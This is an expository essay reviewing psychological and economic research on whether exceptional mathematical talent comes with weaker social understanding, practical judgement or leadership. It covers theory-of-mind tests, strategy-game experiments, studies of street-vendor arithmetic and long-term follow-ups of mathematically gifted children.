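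The test does measure something that other tests of emotion also measure. Its defenders replied to critics by calculating that scores correlate about 0.4 with other tests of recognising emotions, as Hendel and Brysbaert (2026) recount in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*. *Sty in the Mind's Eye* (2021), a meta-analysis of 61 studies, concluded that the test works better as a test of emotion perception than of theory of mind. The difference was small, since scores correlated 0.33 with tests of emotion perception and 0.29 with other tests of theory of mind.

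Vocabulary is a particular concern with the Eyes Test, because test-takers have to know words like "despondent". In *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, Peterson and Miller (2012) gave 42 students a shortened version with a list of definitions. Scores still correlated 0.49 with vocabulary, compared with 0.18 with a pattern test and 0.01 with memory for faces. Because the sample was small, the 0.25 correlation with vocabulary in *Sty in the Mind's Eye* is probably more accurate, but that is still about as strong as the test's correlation with IQ.

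Measurement error makes the 0.24 correlation between IQ and the Eyes Test too low. If the Eyes Test has a reliability of 0.73 and the IQ test has a reliability of 0.90, correcting for both raises the correlation to 0.30. But if the Eyes Test is partly a vocabulary test, some of that 0.30 reflects vocabulary rather than the ability to read people.

It is also uncertain whether any of these tests predict how well people get on with others. Hendel and Brysbaert gave 227 adults four tests of emotion perception, including a revised Eyes Test, along with vocabulary and general knowledge tests and questionnaires about their social lives. The emotion tests correlated strongly with vocabulary and general knowledge, but not with satisfaction with life, close relationships or interest in working with people. People who were better at recognising emotions in short video clips tended to be somewhat less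 socially confident (a correlation of −0.30). Participants reported on their own social lives, and people may judge their own social skills badly. Still, it would be a mistake to treat a high score on these tests as a sign of charm or persuasiveness.

### Is theory of mind mostly general ability?

A correlation of 0.24 suggests that understanding people is largely separate from general ability, but Coyle, Elpers and colleagues (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *General Intelligence (G), Act Scores, And Theory Of Mind*. They estimated *g* from students' English, mathematics and reading scores on the ACT, another American college admissions test. They measured theory of mind with the Eyes Test and a test in which students read short stories about awkward social incidents and work out what the characters thought or felt. They found that *g* correlated 0.65 with a theory-of-mind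 factor. With *g* removed, what remained of the ACT scores had almost no correlation with theory of mind. They attributed theory of mind to "not much more than g".

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Coyle and colleagues' data, *g* correlated only about 0.34 with each theory-of-mind test. The 0.65 is its correlation with a factor representing what the two tests share, which is little, since they correlated just 0.27 with each other. If both tests load equally on this factor, each loading is √0.27, or 0.52, and dividing 0.34 by 0.52 gives 0.65.

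The division removes random error, such as lucky guesses, but also any real skill that only one test measures. If a student were excellent at reading faces but slow to see why a remark in a story was tactless, the factor would exclude much of that skill at reading faces as noise. So 0.65 is closer to the truth if theory of mind is one ability that the tests measure badly, but if it is several abilities that share a name, the factor leaves out most of the relevant skill.

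The evidence favours the view that understanding people takes several abilities rather than one, though not decisively. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, gave 207 adults a set of theory-of-mind tests and found that most had statistically significant but very weak correlations with one another. Unreliable tests would also produce weak correlations, so better tests might reveal a stronger common ability.

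Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, reanalysed an enlarged version of Coyle and colleagues' data, with 278 students who had taken every test. The original method gave a correlation of 0.57 between *g* and the theory-of-mind factor. They also tried a model in which *g* is a weighted total of the three ACT scores, with the weights that fit best. The correlation was almost the same, at 0.56, but English had the largest weight and mathematics had almost none. Removing mathematics from the model made no difference.

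The simple correlations show why. Mathematics correlated 0.68 with English, and English correlated 0.30 with the Eyes Test. If mathematics were linked to the Eyes Test only through what it shares with English, their correlation should be 0.68 × 0.30, or about 0.20, which is what Navarro and colleagues found. For the story test, the same calculation gives 0.22, and the observed correlation was 0.24.

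Navarro and colleagues conclude that language explains much of the link between *g* and theory of mind. This may overstate the role of language, because the English test also measures *g*, and both theory-of-mind tests require reading. A test with no words might show a different pattern. *Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa* (Egeland, 2019) provides a little evidence of this kind. Mensa admits people with IQs in the top 2 percent, and the 63 members tested recognised emotions better than 101 other Norwegians. The members' scores were no more spread out than the other group's, so there was no sign of a subgroup who were unusually bad at it. However, people who join Mensa may be more sociable than other clever people, and the study did not single out mathematicians.

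Coyle and Navarro hardly disagree about mathematics itself. In both analyses, the part of mathematical skill that general ability or language does not explain barely predicts theory of mind. If a student is far better at mathematics than at the rest of her schoolwork, that extra skill is almost no help in predicting how well she understands people.

It is also possible to estimate how strongly mathematics correlates with the theory-of-mind factor. Mathematics correlated 0.22 on average with the two tests, and the tests correlated 0.35 with each other in the larger sample. Dividing 0.22 by √0.35 gives 0.37. A much higher figure comes from Mayer and colleagues, who developed one of the leading tests of emotional intelligence. According to Hendel and Brysbaert, they put its correlation with mathematical and other intelligences at about 0.6 after correction for measurement error. For the 1-in-10,000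 mathematician, the choice between these figures makes a large difference:

| Correlation with mathematics | Source of the figure | Expected score, in standard deviations above average | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Emotional intelligence, in Bryan and Mayer | 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.29 | People-centred and thing-centred abilities, in Bryan and Mayer | 1.1 | 13% |
| 0.37 | Theory-of-mind factor, from Navarro and colleagues' data | 1.4 | 7% |
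| 0.60 | Emotional intelligence, in Mayer and colleagues' later work | 2.2 | 0.3% |

The lower correlations deserve more weight for now because they come from many different tests and research groups. But even a correlation of 0.6 would leave about 1 in 380 of these mathematicians below average in skill with people, so nothing in the table suggests that exceptional mathematics requires even average skill of this kind.

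### The dispute over practical intelligence

Understanding people is only part of practical sense. A good manager also has to know which tasks to put off, when to bend a rule and whom to tell about a problem. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Richard Wagner argued in the 1980s that such skill depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn from experience without being directly taught. They proposed that practical intelligence is separate from academic intelligence and matters at least as much for success.

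Their tests describe a situation at work and list possible responses. A new manager might have to decide how to win her superiors' confidence, with options such as finishing a few visible projects quickly or asking for frequent feedback. Test-takers rate each option and score well if their ratings are close to those of successful people in the same field.

One of their best-known results came from 45 executives on a leadership course. Tacit knowledge correlated 0.61 with performance in a management simulation, while IQ correlated 0.38. Tacit knowledge and IQ were almost uncorrelated. If this held generally, a brilliant mathematician would be no more likely than anyone else to have good practical judgement.

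Linda Gottfredson, an American psychologist who studies intelligence and work, criticised the whole programme in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003). She argued that Sternberg and his colleagues relied on a few poorly documented studies in five occupations, reported their results selectively, and ignored decades of evidence that *g* predicts performance in nearly every job. Tests about one occupation also can't show that a general practical intelligence exists, because a person who knows how to run a sales team may not know how to run a farm. Other critics had already suggested that tacit knowledge was simply job knowledge, which clever people acquire faster.

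Sternberg replied in the same journal that Gottfredson had singled out one part of a much larger body of work that also included teaching experiments and studies in other cultures. One of the cultural studies tested 85 children in a Kenyan village on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which families there often use. The children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on tests of vocabulary and school achievement. Sternberg and his colleagues suggested that some families valued schooling while others expected their children to learn village skills.

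The Kenyan result is good evidence that useful knowledge and good school results don't always go together. It is weaker evidence for a separate intelligence, because the suggested explanation is about how children spend their time. A child who spends her afternoons learning about herbs has less time for homework, however able she is.

Gottfredson has the stronger argument about the executives. Companies had already selected them for ability, and the resulting narrow range of IQs would hide much of any link between IQ and tacit knowledge. Michael McDaniel and colleagues (2001) pooled many studies of similar tests, in which people judge how to handle situations at work, and estimated a correlation of 0.46 with general ability. A later update by McDaniel's group lowered this to about 0.3. If the true figure were 0.46 and the executives' IQs spread half as widely as the population's, the correlation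 among them would be only 0.25, which a sample of 45 could not reliably distinguish from zero. The lead of tacit knowledge over IQ is also uncertain, because the plausible ranges overlap, at about 0.39 to 0.77 for tacit knowledge and 0.10 to 0.61 for IQ.

Practical judgement is related to *g* but distinct from it, since a correlation between 0.3 and 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained. These studies mostly measured IQ or verbal reasoning, so the correlation with mathematics has to be estimated indirectly. If mathematics has a loading of 0.8 on *g*, and *g* is its only link with practical judgement, then mathematics and practical judgement correlate between 0.24 and 0.37. The 1-in-10,000 mathematician would then have a 7 to 18 percent chance of below-average practical judgement, much the same as the chance of being below average at understanding people.

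### Intelligence and leadership

Leadership draws on planning, persuasion and practical judgement, and researchers can measure it without a test, by who becomes a leader and how highly groups or colleagues rate them. In *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correction for range restriction. They noted that this was well below what earlier researchers had believed. The correlation was stronger when observers judged a leader's intelligence than when leaders took a written test, which may be because people assume that an impressive leader must be clever.

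A single correlation can also miss a relationship that rises and then falls. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in seven companies and asked their coworkers to rate their leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted such a peak in 1985, on the theory that leaders persuade best when they are somewhat more intelligent than their followers but can still make themselves understood. The theory implies that the best IQ for a leader depends on the followers, so someone whom a sales department finds hard to follow might lead a research institute very well.

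The ratings describe how managers seemed to behave, and a manager who seems remote may still make good decisions. The sample also had few people with extremely high IQs, so the shape of the curve there is uncertain. If the decline is real, the calculation for the 1-in-10,000 mathematician would be too optimistic when applied to leadership. It assumes that each step up in mathematics brings the same expected gain, but among these managers, average ratings fell as IQ rose above about 120.

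## Experiments with strategy games, bargaining and market arithmetic

Test scores and coworkers' ratings are indirect evidence of how well people deal with others. Economists test this more directly by having people play games against one another for money and seeing who wins. These include a game in which the mathematically correct answer almost always loses.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

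Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Numbers picked at random would average 50, so a player who expects random picks should choose 33. A player who expects everyone else to choose 33 should choose 22, and further steps lead to 15, 10 and so on towards 0. Economists call someone who picks without thinking about the others a level-0 player, someone who picks 33 a level-1 player, and someone who picks 22 a level-2 player.

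There is also a proof that 0 is the answer. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and no sensible player goes above that. If nobody does, the target cannot exceed 44.4, so nobody should go above that either. Repeating the argument rules out every number except 0. If everyone picks 0, nobody can gain by switching, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that every player follows it and expects the others to do the same. Suppose nine players out of ten pick 0 and the tenth picks 50. The average is 5 and the target is 3.3, so any of the nine would have done better with 3. In ordinary groups the target is much further from 0. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* puts it at 24.49 in the first round of the earliest laboratory experiment. A player who picks 0 after doing only the mathematics therefore loses to one who judges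 how far the others will think.

Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared 17 runs of the game with about 8,500 players. Most of them were readers of the Financial Times, the Spanish business daily Expansión or the German science magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft, which had printed the rules and offered prizes. The winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7. From the picks, the researchers estimated what percentage of each group had stopped at each step:

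| Reasoning | Typical pick | Students in a laboratory | Newspaper and magazine readers | People trained in game theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear steps | Any number | 34 | 27 | 11 |
| One step | 33 | 38 | 11 | 17 |
| Two steps | 22 | 18 | 23 | 10 |
| Three steps | 15 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| All the way | 0 or close to it | 0 | 27 | 55 |

The trained group consisted of economists, graduate students and a university class in game theory. More than half of them reasoned all the way to 0, but that pick would probably have lost even if they had played only one another. The estimated shares imply an average pick of about 16, which would have put the target at about 11.

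The researchers looked at 50 readers of the German magazine who had explained their picks with the full argument for 0. Of these, 21 picked a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 allowed for less thorough players and picked higher numbers. In all, 40 of the 50 picked a number below 10, which was too low, since the winning number was 14.7. An eighth-grade mathematics class in Göttingen also guessed too low. The pupils worked out that the numbers keep shrinking, one of them argued that the magazine's readers were quite sophisticated, and the class sent in 0.0228623.

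Readers who collected data did much better. Twenty-one first tried the game on friends, relatives, school classes or other groups, and about half of them picked a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of all readers. One ran an internet contest with 150 people, found a target of 14.81 and entered 14.2. A survey can therefore make up for poor intuition about other people, at least when the only question is which number they will pick.

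A good guess in a single round doesn't prove insight into people, either. The winning number, 14.7, is almost exactly what three steps of reasoning give, so a reader who stopped after three steps out of boredom would have come close by luck.

### Reasoning ability and learning to win

Chess grandmasters are experts at working out what an opponent will do several moves ahead. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to stop and take the larger part of a pot of money, or to pass, which makes the pot grow. On the last turn, the player earns more by stopping, so the other player does better to stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. But both players earn more if they pass for a while.

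Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, describe two experiments in which tournament chess players played this game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69 percent of first movers stopped at once, including every grandmaster. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) repeated the game with similar players and stakes, but only 4 percent stopped at once, none of them grandmasters. The grandmasters in the second experiment could surely follow the backward argument, so they probably passed because they expected their opponents to pass too, which suggests that how someone plays against people depends on more than skill at abstract reasoning.

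For their own experiment, Gill and Prowse gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a Raven test, a standard measure of fluid reasoning in which people choose the piece that completes a visual pattern. They divided the students in each session into a top half and a bottom half by score, then formed groups of three, some entirely from one half and others mixed. Each group played ten rounds of the guessing game, with a target of 70 percent of the average and $6 for the winner of each round. Students saw all three numbers after every round and knew throughout which half each opponent came from.

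In the first round the two halves played alike, with average picks of 42.9 for the better reasoners and 43.6 for the others. They diverged with practice, and in the last two rounds all three players picked 0 in 29 percent of cases in the high-scoring groups and 13 percent in the low-scoring groups.

The mixed groups are more informative because high and low scorers competed directly in them. Over the ten rounds, their average picks differed by only 0.4, but the high scorers won $3.56 more, or about $21.80 compared with $18.20. They must have been better at picking the right number for each round, since they didn't pick lower numbers overall. Gill and Prowse fitted a model of levels of reasoning to the data and found that high scorers reasoned further when their opponents were more able, while low scorers did not adjust.

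Fluid reasoning therefore didn't help people guess what strangers would do, but it helped them somewhat to learn from what the strangers did. Among 270 students who filled in personality questionnaires, the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones also learned faster, though the effect of reasoning was about 75 percent larger.

### Separating reasoning from theory of mind

Gill and Prowse did not measure theory of mind, so their results can't show how much of the high scorers' success came from reading opponents rather than from reasoning. Fe, Gill and Prowse (2020), in *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, measured both abilities in 730 children aged 5 to 12 at five Spanish schools. The children took a Raven test. They also listened to short stories and answered questions about what a character wanted or what one character believed about another's thoughts. Scores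 on the two tests correlated at 0.28, close to the figures for adults.

The children then played a game for tokens that they could exchange for school supplies or vouchers. Each child asked for between 1 and 6 tokens and received them, plus 10 more if the request was exactly one lower than the partner's. A child who ignores the partner asks for 6. A child who expects the partner to ask for 6 should ask for 5, and one who expects 5 should ask for 4. Given the children's requests, asking for 5 was best and earned 6.8 tokens on average, compared with 6 for the safe choice of asking for 6.

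Reasoning ability and theory of mind both helped a little. About 19 percent of all requests were for 5. Children one standard deviation above the average for their age in reasoning were 1.9 percentage points more likely to request 5, and those one standard deviation above in theory of mind were 1.7 points more likely. An extra year of age added 2.0 points. The effect of theory of mind was only borderline statistically significant, but it was clearer when the researchers compared children above and below the median on theory of mind, who differed by about 5 points.

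A second game separated theory of mind from reasoning more sharply. One child chose how to split ten tokens, and the other could then give one back. In one version, the first child could keep eight tokens or five; in the other, two or five. An even split gives the second child five tokens in both versions, but it is generous in the first and selfish in the second. Fe and colleagues found that children with better theory of mind took this difference into account when deciding whether to give a token back. Reasoning scores made no difference to this.

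This fits the earlier finding that mathematical ability is only weakly linked to understanding people. Strong reasoners have an advantage when a game requires several steps of calculation about an opponent, but not when the calculation is trivial and the player has to understand what someone meant by an action.

### From small prizes to real bargaining

These experiments measured general reasoning, and none tested advanced mathematics. People with high Raven scores are more likely to be strong at mathematics, but many never study it beyond school. The game theorists and chess players had training closer to that of mathematicians, but they had practised the relevant reasoning for years, so their results cannot separate talent from experience.

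The stakes were also small. The Arizona students won about $20 each, and the Spanish children earned an average of 55 tokens, each worth 10 euro cents to the older children. People may think harder when the stakes are higher. The newspaper contests are a partial check on this, since their prizes included $800 in cash and two transatlantic air tickets, and readers had at least a week to decide. More readers reached 0 than students did in the laboratory, but the other readers stopped at the same steps as the students. The readers also differed from the students in age and education, so the prizes may not explain the difference.

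A more serious limitation is that players in these games could not talk, so they could not persuade each other. Negotiation experiments come closer to testing persuasion. Typically, two people receive opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, and bargain until they agree or give up. If price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss. But if they must also settle a delivery date, and the buyer cares more about the date while the seller cares more about the price, they can find a deal that suits both. Reasoning should help people find such deals, though it may not help them get the larger share.

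Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, pooled earlier studies and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and numerous personality traits all predicted how negotiations turned out. Wilson, DeRue and colleagues (2016), in a study of personality and bargaining, note that these outcomes were both economic and psychological. Sharma and colleagues traced the long-standing consensus that individual differences matter little in negotiation to an early review, which was based on limited data and predated the studies they pooled.

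Clever people tend to negotiate somewhat differently from others, but emotional skill also matters. Negotiating behaviour is presumably linked a little less strongly to mathematical ability than to cognitive ability, as practical judgement was.

Fe and colleagues also looked outside the laboratory, analysing a study that followed thousands of children from the Avon region of England into their twenties. Theory of mind and cognitive ability at age eight were both associated with better social skills in adulthood, even after the researchers allowed for differences in family and school. Only cognitive ability was associated with higher wages, though the workers were still at the start of their careers.

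### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Practical sense includes using mathematics when a situation calls for it, which can be surprisingly separate from doing mathematics in a classroom. In the classic study, *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985), researchers bought goods from five young street vendors in Recife, Brazil, and later gave them school exercises with the same numbers and operations. The children got 98 percent of the problems right at their stalls, 74 percent as word problems and 37 percent as sums without context.

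They also calculated differently at work. One 12-year-old had to price ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. He knew that three cost 105, added threes until he had nine for 315, and then added one more to reach 350. At school he would have learned to put a zero after the 35.

Five children are too few to rule out other explanations, such as that they had memorised their prices or froze when tested. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,436 working children in Kolkata and Delhi, and added 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience.

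Researchers posing as customers bought odd quantities of two goods from children working in markets, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and paid with a large note. In the first two rounds, at least 95 percent of the children got the total right by their second try, nearly always in their heads. On a standard school test, only 32 percent of those in Kolkata and 15 percent of those in Delhi could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

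The schoolchildren in Delhi had the opposite pattern:

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Sale without paper (real for working children, pretend for schoolchildren) | 85% | 10% |
| Spoken word problem about a market, first try | 36% | 1% |
| Spoken subtraction and division with no context | 45% | 59% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |

Banerjee and colleagues tested simpler explanations for the children's success at market arithmetic. Memorised prices could not explain it, because customers asked for unusual amounts. When the researchers invented a new price for a familiar item, 88 percent of the working children in Delhi still got the answer. Success fell to 61 percent with two goods and unfamiliar units, so the skill weakened on less familiar problems. Few children relied on help, since only 2 percent in Delhi had help from others and one child used a calculator.

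The working children did no better when they heard the division problems instead of reading them, so reading difficulties were not the main problem at school. Offering to pay a random half of one group for correct answers made no measurable difference. In another randomized trial, encouragement and an easier start made the children feel less stressed but did not improve their subtraction.

Unfamiliarity was harder to exclude, because a pretend market is as strange to a schoolchild as a page of sums is to some vendors. The researchers therefore wrote a problem that both groups should recognise. A boy called Vishal goes to the market with 200 rupees. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90, and he buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. The children had to work out how much money he had left, which is 137 rupees. This is the word problem that 36 percent of working children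 and 1 percent of schoolchildren solved. Schoolchildren who got it wrong at first and then received a hint about rounding and breaking the problem down did no better than classmates who simply had a second try.

The two groups seem to have learned different methods. Many working children would turn 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. Some schoolchildren worked out 24 × 8 by writing down eight 24s and adding them, which works with enough paper and time but is impractical at a market stall.

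Some of the contrast may come from the scoring and the sample. In Delhi, the researchers accepted prices rounded to the nearest five rupees, as is normal in Indian markets, which slightly raises the market scores relative to those for bare sums. The same rule applied to the schoolchildren's pretend sales, so it can't explain the gap between the groups. The groups also differed in family background, and in one comparison the children who sold in markets had completed about one year less of school.

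The study is weaker evidence about mathematical talent than it appears from the table. The schoolchildren had not mastered arithmetic, which partly explains why they failed in the market, and a gifted pupil would probably solve Vishal's problem in seconds. The working children show a clearer separation between the two skills, but they had the practical skill without the formal one, so they are not evidence against the claim that mathematical talent requires practical sense.

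Geoffrey Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* (1988) reports that child sweet sellers who had been to school used limited parts of school mathematics in their trade. In Delhi, however, vendors who were still at school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on Vishal's.

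## Follow-ups of mathematically gifted children

The market children in India were good at practical arithmetic but weak at school mathematics. For more than fifty years, psychologists in the United States have been following children with an exceptional talent for formal mathematics into adulthood. If that talent usually came with weaknesses in other abilities, few of these children should have succeeded in fields such as law or management.

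### How the children were chosen

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who now direct it at Vanderbilt University, describe its methods in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006). Children who scored in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test could take the SAT, usually at 12 or 13. The SAT is meant for college applicants four or five years older, so it can distinguish between very able children who all score near the top of school tests. The maximum score on each part is 800.

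Few of the children had studied algebra, so they had to work out many of the mathematics problems for themselves. Lubinski and Benbow argue that the SAT therefore tests reasoning more in these children than in older students, who have studied the material in class.

The study has five groups, with more than 5,000 people in all:

| Years of selection | People | Entry requirement | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
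| 1972–1974 | 2,188 | SAT mathematics 390 or verbal 370 | Top 1 in 100 |
| 1976–1979 | 778 | SAT mathematics 500 or verbal 430 | Top 1 in 200 |
| 1980–1983 | 501 | SAT mathematics 700 or verbal 630 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
| 1992–1997 | 1,130 | Top 3% on any part of a school achievement test | Top 3 in 100 |
| 1992 | 714 | A place in a leading American graduate department in science, engineering or mathematics | – |

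A high score in either part was enough, so many participants are better with words than with numbers, despite the study's name.

The top 1 percent covers a wide range of ability. Children who scored at least 500 could complete a full high school course in three weeks at a summer programme, and those who scored at least 700 could cover twice as much. About 30 percent of those who scored at least 500 in either part later earned doctorates, compared with 50 percent of those who scored at least 700.

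### Careers four decades later

The largest follow-up is *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014). It covers 1,037 men and 613 women from the first two groups, all of whom had been in the top 1 percent in mathematical reasoning at age 13. They were about 50 when surveyed.

About 540 of them, or 33 percent, had a doctorate (including medical and law degrees), compared with just under 2 percent of Americans. About 8 percent held at least one patent, compared with about 1 percent of Americans, and the group held 681 patents in total. More of them were top executives at Fortune 500 or other well-known companies (38) or lawyers at major firms or organisations (40) than had tenure at a major research university (about 68).

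Roughly 28 percent of the people the researchers approached did not respond, and they may have been less successful than those who did. But even if none of them had a doctorate, about 24 percent of the whole group would have one, which is twelve times the national rate.

People in the 1-in-10,000 group did better still. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 of them with 586 graduate students from leading science departments. By their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful, although the first group had qualified through a single test taken before age 13. *Who rises to the top* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 of the 1-in-10,000 group to age 38 and found that many held leadership positions in business, health care, law, universities and science.

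One programme's results might partly reflect its particular children or the help it gave them. In *When lightning strikes twice*, Makel et al. (2016) traced 259 people who had met the same 1-in-10,000 standard in a separate talent search run by Duke University.

| | Top 1 in 100, age about 50 | Top 1 in 10,000, age about 50 | Duke's top 1 in 10,000, age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,650 | 334 | 259 |
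| Doctorate | 33% | 53% | 37% |
| Tenure at a major research university | 4.1% | 11% | 4.3% |
| At least one patent | 8% | 16% | 9% |

The Duke figures are lower than those for the original 1-in-10,000 group, but the Duke participants were ten years younger. The researchers also collected their information through web searches (Medical Xpress, 2016), which can miss a degree or patent that a person would mention in a survey. The replication supports the general finding that such children achieve far more than most people, but it cannot show whether Duke's participants did as well as the original group.

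### Were they good only at mathematics?

Of the 1-in-10,000 children, 94 percent scored in the top 1 percent on both halves of the SAT, according to a summary of Kell and colleagues' study by the Fordham Institute, an American education think tank.

The 94 percent figure is higher than the correlations in earlier sections would predict. Mathematics and English correlated 0.68 among the college students in Navarro and colleagues' study. If scores were normally distributed with that correlation, only about two thirds of the children would have had the lower of their two scores in the top 1 percent. A figure of 94 percent implies a correlation of about 0.83.

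The gap is less surprising than it looks because colleges select their students, and this range restriction probably lowered the 0.68. The correlation among all teenagers may be closer to 0.8. The cut-offs for the top 1 percent were also approximate, and children who were weak in one subject may have been less likely to take the SAT. Still, there is no sign here of the weaker link between mathematical and verbal ability among the very able that a strong version of Spearman's law of diminishing returns would predict.

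### Ability tilt

Most of these children were nevertheless clearly better at one subject than the other. **Ability tilt** is the difference between a person's mathematical and verbal scores. Take two invented 12-year-olds:

| | SAT mathematics | SAT verbal | Total | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 720 | 520 | 1,240 | +200 |
| Ben | 560 | 680 | 1,240 | −120 |

Anna and Ben have the same total score, and both qualify for the 1-in-10,000 group. Anna, who has a mathematical tilt, qualifies through her mathematics score, and Ben, who has a verbal tilt, through his verbal score. Even their lower scores are well above the 1-in-200 cut-offs, so neither child has a weak subject by ordinary standards.

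A raw difference in SAT points slightly exaggerates mathematical tilt. A mathematics score of 700 is about as rare at this age as a verbal score of 630, so a child with those scores is equally exceptional in both subjects but has a tilt of +70. Researchers often avoid this by converting both scores to standard deviations from the average before subtracting.

Coyle's 2018 review, *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, reports that the total score in the study predicted people's level of education and income, while tilt predicted their field. People like Anna tended to earn science degrees, take engineering jobs and obtain patents, and people like Ben tended to earn humanities degrees, write books and work as journalists. Makel et al. found the same pattern at Duke, even though nearly all the participants had mathematical and verbal abilities far above those of a typical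 person with a PhD.

Tilt also predicted college subjects and jobs in a representative sample of young Americans, with an average standardised effect of about 0.35. The finding therefore isn't limited to gifted people.

People who excel at both mathematics and language can choose among many careers, and those who are stronger in language often go into law or the humanities. The people who remain in mathematics will tend to be stronger in mathematics than in language. Because many people with both talents choose other work, someone who met only professional mathematicians might mistakenly conclude that mathematical talent comes with weaker verbal skills.

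### Is tilt independent of general ability?

Coyle reports that tilt is unrelated to *g*. This is surprising at first, because *g* usually accounts for most of what mental tests can predict. But the independence comes largely from the arithmetic. Suppose mathematics and verbal scores both have a loading of 0.8 on *g*:

mathematics = 0.8*g* + *m*

verbal = 0.8*g* + *v*

Here *m* and *v* are the parts of the math and verbal scores that are specific to each subject. The total is 1.6*g* + *m* + *v*, so it depends heavily on *g*. The tilt is *m* − *v*, because *g* cancels out. If the verbal loading were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the tilt would be 0.1*g* + *m* − *v*, which would correlate only about 0.11 with *g*. Although the tilt contains little or no *g*, it predicts careers decades later.

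Coyle also found that, with *g* removed, people with unusually high mathematics scores tended to have lower verbal ability (an effect of −0.32). His explanation is that students who invest more time in mathematics have less time for reading. Part of the effect is again arithmetic, because once we subtract people's general level, anyone above their own average in one subject has to be below it in another.

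Coyle's later work complicates the claim of independence. In *Effects of Age and Processing Speed on Tilt are Primarily Linear* (2025), he analysed 6,969 Americans aged 13 to 17 and measured the size of the gap between their academic ability and their knowledge of technical subjects such as electronics and car mechanics. It correlated with *g* at 0.06 to 0.27, so teenagers with higher *g* had slightly more uneven profiles. The gap also grew a little with age, as the investment theory predicts.

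A second paper, *Age and Sex Differences in Spatial and Mechanical Tilt in Adolescence* (2025), found that tilt towards mathematics or verbal ability increased with age, while tilt towards mechanical or spatial ability decreased. Coyle's explanation would fit this too, since schools spend far more time on academic subjects than on machinery.

If investment explains most tilt, then tilt is weaker evidence that the underlying talents are separate. The same objection applied to the Kenyan children's knowledge of herbal medicine. It is weaker for the gifted children, because researchers measured their tilt at 12 or 13, before most had studied much mathematics. Still, a child who loves numbers may already have spent years playing with them.

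### Leaders and equally able peers

Tilt helps predict which field a person enters, but not who will reach the top. In *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) used the SAT and a values questionnaire to try to predict who would reach the top. The questionnaire asks people to weigh six kinds of value, such as theoretical, economic and social, against one another, so a higher score on one means a lower score on others.

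The researchers combined the scores into two weighted sums, one for mathematics and science and one for the humanities. An earlier study had chosen the weights to predict the participants' college degrees at 23. Bernstein and colleagues reused them unchanged for 677 people about 35 years after the original tests, so they could not adjust the weights to fit careers they already knew about. By then about 10 percent of the group had become eminent, according to the blog post *Annals of Psychometry* (2019). Eminence meant something like a full professorship at a research university, a senior post at a Fortune 500 company or an award for journalism. The two sums distinguished people who became eminent in different fields.

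They then applied the same weights to 605 leading science graduate students assessed at about age 25. The Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, a research centre at the university, reports that the result held when they checked the students' careers 25 years later. But each weighted sum mixes abilities with values, so we can't tell from this study which mattered more.

McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest*, looked at the separate measures in the full group of 714 graduate students. They classed 152 as leaders by age 50 and compared them with the rest:

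- **Ability:** The leaders' scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, were not significantly different from the others'.
- **Interests and values:** The profiles were mostly similar. Male leaders had somewhat stronger scientific interests and cared more about theory.
- **Personality:** Leaders of both sexes had described themselves in graduate school as more dominant and self-confident.
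- **Working hours:** In their mid-thirties, male leaders worked 56.5 hours a week and other men 49.4. The figures for women were 51.9 and 46.0.

The result for ability is the least informative. The average GRE mathematics score was 742 out of 800, and about 30 percent of the men had the maximum, so the test could hardly show whether differences in ability mattered. But a Vanderbilt thesis, *Accomplishments of top science and engineering graduate students after graduate school*, found that mathematical ability helped to predict success, along with scientific and social interests.

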